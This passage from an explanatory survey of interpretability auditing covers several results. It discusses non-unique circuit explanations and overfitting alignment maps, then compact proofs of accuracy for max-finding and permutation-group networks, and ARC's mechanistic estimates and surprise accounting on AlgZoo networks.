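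Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where their steps might happen. For each algorithm, they found mappings with an interchange accuracy of 100%, for a total of 159, not counting narrower versions of the same mapping. These explanations already pass the interchange test, so they are the more serious problem for an auditor. But two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, which makes the test unusually easy to pass.

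Larger networks had many more explanations. The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons on various logic gates and counted the explanations in each. These are the median counts for the smallest and largest networks:

| Method | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 | 3,700 |

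Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. This suggests networks with little spare capacity might be easier to audit.

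The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced what those layers compute.

The number of explanations may not matter if they all predict the network's behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reasoning works for an auditor as long as the predictions agree on everything the audit covers. "A or B" and "A" agree on every input to the unmodified network, but if further training changed neuron B, only "A or B" would predict an effect. Competing explanations can also describe substantively different procedures, such as the two algorithms that researchers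 have found in networks for modular addition.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. A difference of one neuron would also be a weak reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

A more promising response is to require an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. Each of the 85 circuits produced the right answer with the rest of the network removed, which shows that each circuit can produce the answer but not that the intact network relies on it. An auditor could also remove the circuit and check whether the remaining parts still give the right answer. If they do, the explanation leaves out a second route. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which every state of the network has a counterpart in the explanation and the auditor has to justify each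 omission by its effects, though nobody has yet shown that this would leave only one explanation.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

The number of possible explanations grows further if the alignment map can be complicated. Sutter and colleagues' proof that any network can match any algorithm relies on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. This is true of text.
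- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network gives correct answers on the task.

Since each input has its own activations, a map can match them to that input and to the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can compute the answer the algorithm would give and output activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. The network then passes every interchange test, whatever it normally does with those activations. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, because the map needs perfect information about the inputs and the network.

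The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so the researchers tested whether training could find one. They used linear maps, like the one in the example with two neurons, and more powerful maps that were themselves neural networks. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and has to determine whether both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal items. With linear maps, the match with a sensible algorithm got much worse in the third layer. An auditor might conclude that the network had finished using the algorithm's variables by then. With the more powerful maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. These maps also achieved a match of more than 80% on a network with random weights.

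The researchers then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task called indirect object identification. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is Juana. Their algorithm checks whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B and answers accordingly. The perfect alignments with untrained models came from this task, where powerful maps achieved them at every model size, even though only the two larger models learned the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map aligned almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem assumes a network that already solves the task, so the problem in practice extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

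One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which followed the largest model's own progress much more closely. However, some networks store information in ways that a linear map can't read, so this restriction could lead an auditor to reject a correct explanation. Even some linear maps reached a higher interchange accuracy than the model's task accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

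An auditor can also test the maps on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps for indirect object identification on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low. Those maps had apparently memorised facts about particular names. An auditor could also run the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If the untrained network scores about as well, the match is little evidence of what the trained network learned.

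### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits that both pass might describe the same mechanism. In a similar result from Huang and colleagues, ten networks with seven different sets of connections all translated into the same program. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested for shared mechanisms in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering D after "A B C D … A B C". The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

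The circuits looked different, especially in the largest model. On average, two circuits for the same band shared 39% of their combined connections, and two circuits for different bands shared 37%. Most of the difference also appears when one repeats the search for a single band, but a researcher who ran ACDC only once per band would not see this and could easily conclude that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

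To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers added the connections found for only one condition to those shared by all five. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered 99% or more of the accuracy that those shared by all five lacked. Connections found for only one condition therefore seem to be interchangeable extras that ACDC happened to keep.

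Interchange interventions also succeeded at least 94% of the time in the four larger models, and it made almost no difference whether the two inputs came from the same band. This is weaker evidence, because the best results came from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then, the network has probably computed the answer, so the swap would transfer that answer no matter how the network computed it. The perfect score for the whole sum in GPT-2 small has the same weakness.

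A method that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of them, removing parts of the network confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these six, circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections found for only one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms. They could still miss differences in which token positions the network uses, since the circuits did not distinguish between positions.

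The study also found that a circuit's score depends heavily on which connections remain during the test. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those their method did not select. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. An auditor who wants to test a particular circuit should keep only the connections it contains.

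*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that follows one also follows the other. This definition compares all the networks that follow each explanation, so it doesn't require choosing a single correct circuit.

The researchers applied their method to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this works reliably, an auditor could examine Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is too large to examine as closely. But the method makes variants of each model by altering parts that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. If those studies overlooked a part that matters, some variants might not follow the original procedure, and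 the score would be unreliable.

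## Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

An explanation can score well on an intervention test even if it leaves out part of the network or gets part of it wrong. In a compact proof, researchers assume that everything the explanation leaves out harms the network's answers as much as possible, then prove a minimum accuracy for the network under that assumption. Three papers had explained the same kind of network in three ways, and this method gave useful results there when interventions had not.

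### How a compact proof works

The central part of a compact proof is a program called a verifier. It takes a network's weights θ and an explanation π and returns a number V that is never higher than the network's true accuracy:

V(θ, π) ≤ accuracy(θ), for every θ and every π

Researchers prove this inequality once, by hand. Running the verifier on one network's weights then completes the proof for that network, so the number of operations in the run is a good measure of the proof's length. Because the inequality holds for every π, a false explanation can lower the bound, even to zero, but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

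Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One returns 0 as the lower bound on accuracy for every network, which is valid but useless. The other, brute force, tries every input. No bound can be tighter than the one brute force gives, so it serves as the baseline, and an explanation helps only if it makes the proof shorter than the brute-force one.

Suppose we explain a maximum-finding network by claiming that it ignores the order of the four numbers in its list. If this were exactly true, a verifier could check just one order of each list, reducing the number of lists from 16,777,216 to 766,480. In a real network, order has a small effect, so the verifier calculates the most that order could change any score and counts a list as correct only if the right answer leads by more than that. This rules out few lists if the explanation is nearly right, and almost all of them if it is badly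 wrong.

Gross and colleagues, who introduced compact proofs, call this worst-case treatment pessimal ablation. It gives unexplained activations their most harmful values, whereas causal scrubbing measures an average effect. A verifier can either compute an unexplained part of the network in full, which lengthens the proof, or assume the worst case for it, which loosens the bound. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a tighter bound, or both.

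### Proofs for the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for their maximum-finding networks and ran each strategy on all 151 networks. These are four of them:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Try every list | 2<sup>47</sup> (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.31% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
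| Group the small numbers together | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| The same, without separating averages | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 34.9% | 2<sup>13</sup> |

The last column gives the number of values one would still need to look up to describe the network fully if the proof's assumptions were true. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 2<sup>24</sup> lists, or 2<sup>30</sup> values in total.

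The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the list 3, 9, 7, 4, the largest number is 9. The last number, 4, also matters because the network's answer is read from the last position. The 3 and the 7 might push the output towards a wrong answer, but a mixture of the two can't push it further than repeating whichever is worse. The verifier therefore only has to check lists made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64 × 64 × 64, or 262,144, ways to choose these three, and the verifier assumes the least favourable order for each.

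The third proof avoids checking every choice of three numbers. It uses the finding that the last number in the list hardly affects how much attention each number gets. Numbers well below the maximum all get little attention, so the verifier can treat them as a group and assume that the head copies the most harmful one.

A proof can check fewer combinations by finding the worst case for each part of the network separately, but these worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose one part adds 0 to the right answer's lead for small numbers and 10 for large ones, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average effect of one part into the other before finding the minimums. In this example, the first part then always adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so the bound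 is 10. In their actual proofs, this step raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. Some of the proofs describe attention by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In networks where this ratio was higher, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

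Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs further because of how small errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and describing the final product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first, without ever multiplying them in full, would take less computation, but the verifier then has to allow for the worst way in which the separate errors could combine. This worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial.

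Ten errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 3, but a proof that has no information about the signs must allow for 10. Multiplication widens this gap because each step can magnify earlier errors. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. Researchers can allow for typical errors instead of the worst ones, as the mechanistic estimates in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) do, but they then lose the guarantee.

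### Networks that combine permutations

Gross and colleagues understood their networks before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. For networks that combine permutations, however, trying to write a proof exposed gaps in what researchers thought they knew.

A permutation is a rearrangement. The set of all 120 permutations of five objects is called S5. To multiply two permutations, x and y, one carries out y and then x. The order matters. If y swaps the first two objects and x reverses the row, then carrying out y first turns ABCDE into BACDE and then EDCAB, while carrying out x first gives DECBA. The product is always one of the 120 permutations, and one can undo every permutation, so S5 is what mathematicians call a group.

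The network receives x and y and has to name their product, xy. There are 120 × 120, or 14,400, possible inputs. Each permutation contributes one number to every neuron in a single hidden layer. The neuron adds the two numbers, turns a negative sum into 0, and raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers:

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> out<sub>i</sub>(z) · ReLU(left<sub>i</sub>(x) + right<sub>i</sub>(y))

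After training, such networks answer almost every input correctly.

### Matrices, cosets and sets of vectors

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gave the first explanation. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to multiplying permutations. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them. For each possible answer z, it then multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes z and computes the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

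In the simplest representation, each permutation is a 5 × 5 matrix of 0s and 1s, and the trace is the number of objects that stay in place. If z is the right answer, undoing it puts every object back, so the trace is 5. For any wrong answer, the trace is at most 3. The main representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network is a 4 × 4 version of this one, with every trace lower by one.

The evidence looked strong. The traces from two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the scores with this approximation, the network's loss fell by 70%. They also reported finding the product matrices in the activations, and removing the parts they considered noise did not harm performance.

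Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are sets of permutations where multiplying any two members gives another member. For example, the 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup. Multiplying each of them by the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the fifth object to first place.

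One kind of neuron in this explanation detects whether the product moves the fifth object to first place. Since y acts first, it moves the object to some place, and x then moves the contents of some place to first place. The neuron adds one number from each row of this table:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y moves the fifth object to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
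| x moves the contents of this place to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both refer to the same place, the object ends up first and the numbers sum to zero; otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The neuron stays off when the sum is zero or negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect negative sums. When either neuron is on, the object can't have ended up first, and the network favours answers that put it elsewhere. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify the permutation.

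Stander and colleagues found that the great majority of neurons gave almost the same number to every permutation in a coset. They also offered another explanation for the traces. If the network counts the cosets that a possible answer shares with the right answer, its scores will correlate with the traces even though it never computes them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this dispute to illustrate that there are no agreed criteria for choosing between two contradictory explanations that both appear valid.

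*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives the third explanation, which combines the other two. It is easiest to picture for permutations of four objects. Every rearrangement of a tetrahedron's four corners corresponds to a rotation or reflection, which can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix. The matrices of this representation therefore permute the four vectors that point from the centre to the corners. For S5, the corresponding matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

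Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors from the set, b and b′, and all neurons for the same set share a direction a. Up to a scaling factor, the neuron's activation is

ReLU( a · (x<sup>−1</sup>b) − a · (y b′) )

Here y b′ is the vector that y moves b′ to, and x<sup>−1</sup>b is the vector that x moves to b. If the product xy moves b′ to b, these two vectors are the same and the neuron is off. When the neuron is on, it lowers the scores of answers that move b′ to b more than it lowers the scores of other answers. The neurons that would lower the right answer's score the most are therefore always off. In the coset example, the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are the positions of the five vectors along a.

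Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights fit both earlier descriptions exactly when they come from such a set of vectors. The earlier descriptions did not explain how the neurons work together. In the new explanation, every pair of vectors has a neuron, all pairs carry equal weight, and the input weights determine the output weights. This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first and ten for the second, so covering every pair takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

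### From an idealized network to a bound

Wu and colleagues' verifier receives the network's weights and a label for each neuron that gives its representation and vectors. It works in four steps:

1. It checks that the matrices really permute the vectors and that the neurons share the same a and the same weighting. It then builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealized network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
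3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose because its weights differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. Their share of all inputs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the margin is 10 points. If the right answer's score is at most 4 points lower in the real network, and every wrong answer's score is at most 3 points higher, the right answer still leads by at least 3 points, so the real network must answer correctly.

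The second step needs only one input. In the idealized network, the score of an answer z depends only on x<sup>−1</sup>zy<sup>−1</sup>, which is the permutation that moves nothing if z is the right answer. Changing the input only changes which answer gets which of the same 120 scores, and the right answer always gets the same one, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs.

The third step still goes through every input, but it saves time by not computing the 120 scores. Instead, it compares the hidden neurons of the two networks and uses the size of the output weights to bound how much any score could differ between them. If the number of permutations in the group doubled, brute force would take about eight times as long and the verifier about four times as long.

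For the coset explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a separate verifier. It builds an idealized network by averaging each neuron's numbers over the cosets, and allows for the worst case wherever the explanation does not determine a detail. For example, the explanation does not determine which weights the network has. Many sets of weights cancel for the right coset, but some also give sums close to zero for other products, which would make the neuron useless.

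### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, each with 128 hidden neurons. Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network and showed that their average accuracy was 100%. The coset verifier guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% for every network. Its idealized networks favoured the right answer, but the margin was always smaller than their possible difference from the real networks. The matrix explanation gave no useful bound either, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

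With the third explanation, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The average bound was only 50.4%, because most bounds were close to either 100% or zero. Wu and colleagues examined the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, so the bounds for the 45 that did not fit must have been close to zero.

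Each of these 45 networks departed from the explanation in at least one of two ways. In some, the direction a varied between neurons. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Some networks had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the complete sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. All 100 networks fitted the descriptions of individual neurons in both earlier papers, so checking those descriptions could not have shown that nearly half of the networks worked differently.

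The explanation covers fewer networks for some other groups. It failed to fit 48% of the networks for permutations of four objects and 78% of those for A5, the 60 permutations in S5 made from an even number of swaps.

The 0.75 seconds do not include the time to find the explanation. Wu and colleagues' program labels the neurons automatically, but one step is unreliable, so they ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. Choosing the best result is harmless because no labels can raise the bound above the true accuracy. Running all 14,400 inputs is still the better way to find out only how accurate such a network is, but the proof is useful as a test of the explanation.

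### Interventions that supported the wrong explanation

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation with interventions, and every result agreed with their predictions. To find out how much this proved, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where counting starts again at 0 after 52. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are 0 by itself and the whole set, so these networks cannot use the coset procedure. The table gives the average accuracy of 128 networks for each task:

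| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' numbers | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that raises the sums on average | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that lowers the sums on average | 98% | 83.17% |

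Every change affected both tasks in the same direction. The interventions were tests that could have refuted the coset explanation, for instance if exchanging the weights had made no difference. Passing them supported the explanation only weakly, because networks that use another procedure also pass them.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which had seemed especially convincing evidence for the coset explanation. Stander and colleagues called this a very strange property that the matrix explanation does not predict. The third explanation accounts for it without relying on cosets. ReLU(s) equals half of s plus half of its absolute value. The first halves cancel when summed over all the neurons, so only the absolute values affect the scores. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles every activation, which lowers the loss by making a network that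 is already right more confident.

An auditor can apply the same check to any set of interventions by also running them on a network known to use a different procedure. If the results look alike for both networks, the interventions can't distinguish the two procedures.

### What a loose bound means

A bound of 0% does not show that the coset explanation is false. The neurons do follow cosets, as the third explanation implies they should. The bound also depends on how the informal explanation is turned into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, so someone else might get a better bound from the same explanation.

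There is some evidence that the explanation was also incomplete. Wu and colleagues found additional conditions under which the coset procedure would always give the right answer, and the trained networks did not closely meet these conditions. The third explanation also produced tight bounds for many networks of the same kind, so the method can succeed on this task.

They conclude that a tight bound from a fast verifier is strong evidence for an explanation, while a loose one is only weak evidence against it. The result also depends on which quantity the proof bounds. Wu and colleagues got no meaningful bounds when they tried to adapt their proofs to the loss, which also depends on how confident the network is.

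Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because the method measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Jaburi also worked on the third explanation, so their assessment is not independent. They add that nobody yet knew how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

### Attempts to extend the method

One obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activations of many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof follows the difference between the real activations and this description from layer to layer:

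error after layer l ≤ K<sub>l</sub> · (error after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

K<sub>l</sub> is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference. If K<sub>l</sub> is 3 for every layer, an error of 0.1 could grow to 8.1 after four layers, even without any new errors. The same compounding limited the proofs for the maximum-finding networks.

Some of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the rest as error. In a crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature made up only 30% of the total on average. Penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but made its description of the activations about 20% less accurate. The resulting bounds are informative within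 a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The explicit error formula also covers only MLP layers, so attention and layer normalization still need one.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of bound for language models. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler replacement for it and reading the replacement's features. Ladner and Althoff ask how far the two can differ, not just for one sentence but for every set of activations in a region around it, which they construct from versions of the sentence with synonyms. A replacement for an MLP layer passes with tolerance δ if

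|MLP(h) − replacement(h)| ≤ δ, for every h in the region and every output number

The verifier proves an upper limit on the largest difference between a replacement and the original, and a separate search for bad cases gives a lower limit. Comparing the two limits helps distinguish a loose proof from a poor explanation. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements really were less faithful there.

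Training a replacement with this kind of proof in mind reduced the proven difference by about 90% in one layer of GPT-2, but only two or three of the replacement's 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 throughout the region. GPT-2 may be part of the reason, since its next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. The proofs also cover each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot track a region of inputs through the whole model.

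Other proofs concern training instead of a finished network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks learn to multiply group elements when they train on the complete multiplication table. It assumes an idealized form of training that first fixes the direction of each neuron's weights and then adjusts their scale. This kind of theorem can explain why representations appear in these networks, but an auditor would still have to check whether a particular network fits the pattern. Nearly half of Wu and colleagues' 100 networks did not fit the pattern they had described, although all had the same design and training data.

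## Measuring how much of a small network has been explained

Compact proofs must allow for the worst case in whatever an explanation leaves out, so the shorter ones give loose bounds. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their weights, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimating a network's accuracy instead of bounding it, and judging an explanation by the quality of the estimate.

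In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks on which researchers can try this. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but failed.

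### Estimating accuracy without sampling

The usual way to measure a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the right answers. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 runs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. This method relies on the untested inputs resembling the tested ones.

A mechanistic estimate has to follow from the structure of the network, so it can't assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. For a network that picks one of ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict this rule is. Suppose a rough analysis of a network that reads strings of n bits suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 strings. Sampling would estimate the average as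 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its estimate only for the strings it has checked, which gives 100/2<sup>n</sup>, practically 0 for long strings. It may raise the estimate to 1 only when someone finds a reason in the weights for the other strings to give 1 as well.

ARC accepts this handicap because it wants to predict behaviour too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of a disaster is 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating the three probabilities would take about three million runs, whereas observing a disaster would take about 10<sup>18</sup>.

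The first of ARC's two standards compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that allows an estimator to achieve

average squared error ≤ (variance of the network's output) / N

in about the time that N runs would take. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with N runs. There is an obvious loophole, since the explanation could simply state the network's accuracy. ARC closes it by requiring good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the network. For the AlgZoo networks, one can add noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy significantly, and average the estimator's error over many noisy versions.

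Unlike proofs, these estimates rely on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, so new structure can overturn them. One might guess in the same way that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. Even so, ARC's estimates for the maximum-finding network were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds that Gross and colleagues proved.

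### Surprise accounting

ARC's second standard, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a network's performance remains once one has an explanation. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly calling one fair coin toss. An explanation costs bits too, because each pattern it points to could have turned out otherwise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

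ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each of those outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. A reader then notices three things about the circuit, one after another:

| What the reader has noticed | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
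| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the top and bottom halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns mean the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the final OR is always true.

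Full understanding in ARC's sense requires the total surprise to be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which is roughly how far training narrowed down the possible weights. For example, if training had to make 40 independent coin tosses come out right, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise leaves nothing to explain. By this measure, a lookup table adequately explains a network that has memorised facts, if no other explanation has a lower total.

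### Two numbers and ten weights

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and reports the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. It is a recurrent network with two neurons, A and B. The researchers used what they learned from it to build a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons end up as

A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀)
B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

and the score is A − B for the first position and B − A for the second. For the numbers 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

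The trained network does nearly the same with less tidy weights. One can rescale its neurons without changing its outputs, and for positive x₀ they then end up as

A = ReLU(x₁ − a·x₀)
B = ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁)

where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. For negative x₀, the formulas have the same form with different constants. This divides the possible inputs into six regions, three for each sign of x₀, and within each region the difference between the two scores is a simple linear formula.

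In four of the regions, only one neuron is on. If it is A, then x₁ is larger and the network correctly picks the first position. If it is B, x₁ is smaller and the network correctly picks the second. Errors are possible only in the two regions where both neurons are on, which contain all the pairs of nearly equal numbers. There, the difference between the scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with positive coefficients a₀ and a₁. The network would never make a mistake if these were exactly equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, so the network can go wrong only if the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%.

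The error rate follows from this by geometry. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so if one plots them as a point (x₀, x₁), every direction from the origin is equally likely. The network switches its answer along a line that is tilted from the diagonal x₀ = x₁ by about 2<sup>−12</sup> radians. The points between the two lines form one thin wedge for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. Their share of the full circle is

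2 · 2<sup>−12</sup> / 2π = 1 / (2π · 2<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the error rate that the researchers measured. The estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise adds up as follows:

| Check | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
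| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2<sup>11</sup> in both of the other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the calculation is essentially exact. Whether 40 bits amounts to full understanding depends on how many bits of optimisation training supplied, which nobody has measured. ARC calls it plausible that the two numbers match, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. The only firm upper limit it gives on the bits of optimisation is the space the weights take up, which is rather loose, since it would be 320 bits at the common 32 bits per weight.

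### Three numbers and 32 weights

Checking every region is brute force, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network has four neurons and takes a list of three numbers, and the researchers consider it already too deep for a brute-force explanation to be acceptable. Its weights are approximately symmetrical in several ways, so one calculation can cover several regions. The network's accuracy is 98.5%, and the researchers estimated it twice, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation.

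They found that this roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than they are about the smaller one. They could also build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

### Ten numbers and 432 weights

The network that defeated them has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. There are too many regions to check even with symmetries, so the researchers looked for neurons whose values mean something. They found five, which they refer to by number. After rescaling, these neurons change approximately as follows whenever the network reads a new number x, with the previous step's values on the right:

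```
n2 = n2 + n4
n4 = ReLU(x - (n2 + n4))
n7 = ReLU((n2 + n4) - x)
n6 = ReLU(n2 - x)
n1 = ReLU((n2 + n4 + n6 - n7) - x)
```

The sum n2 + n4 is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number was negative. This makes part of the network a running maximum, spread over two neurons: n2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and n4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. One can prove this by induction, as for ordinary code. For the list 4, 9, 6, 5, the values are:

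| Number just read | n2 | n4 | n7 | n6 | n1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

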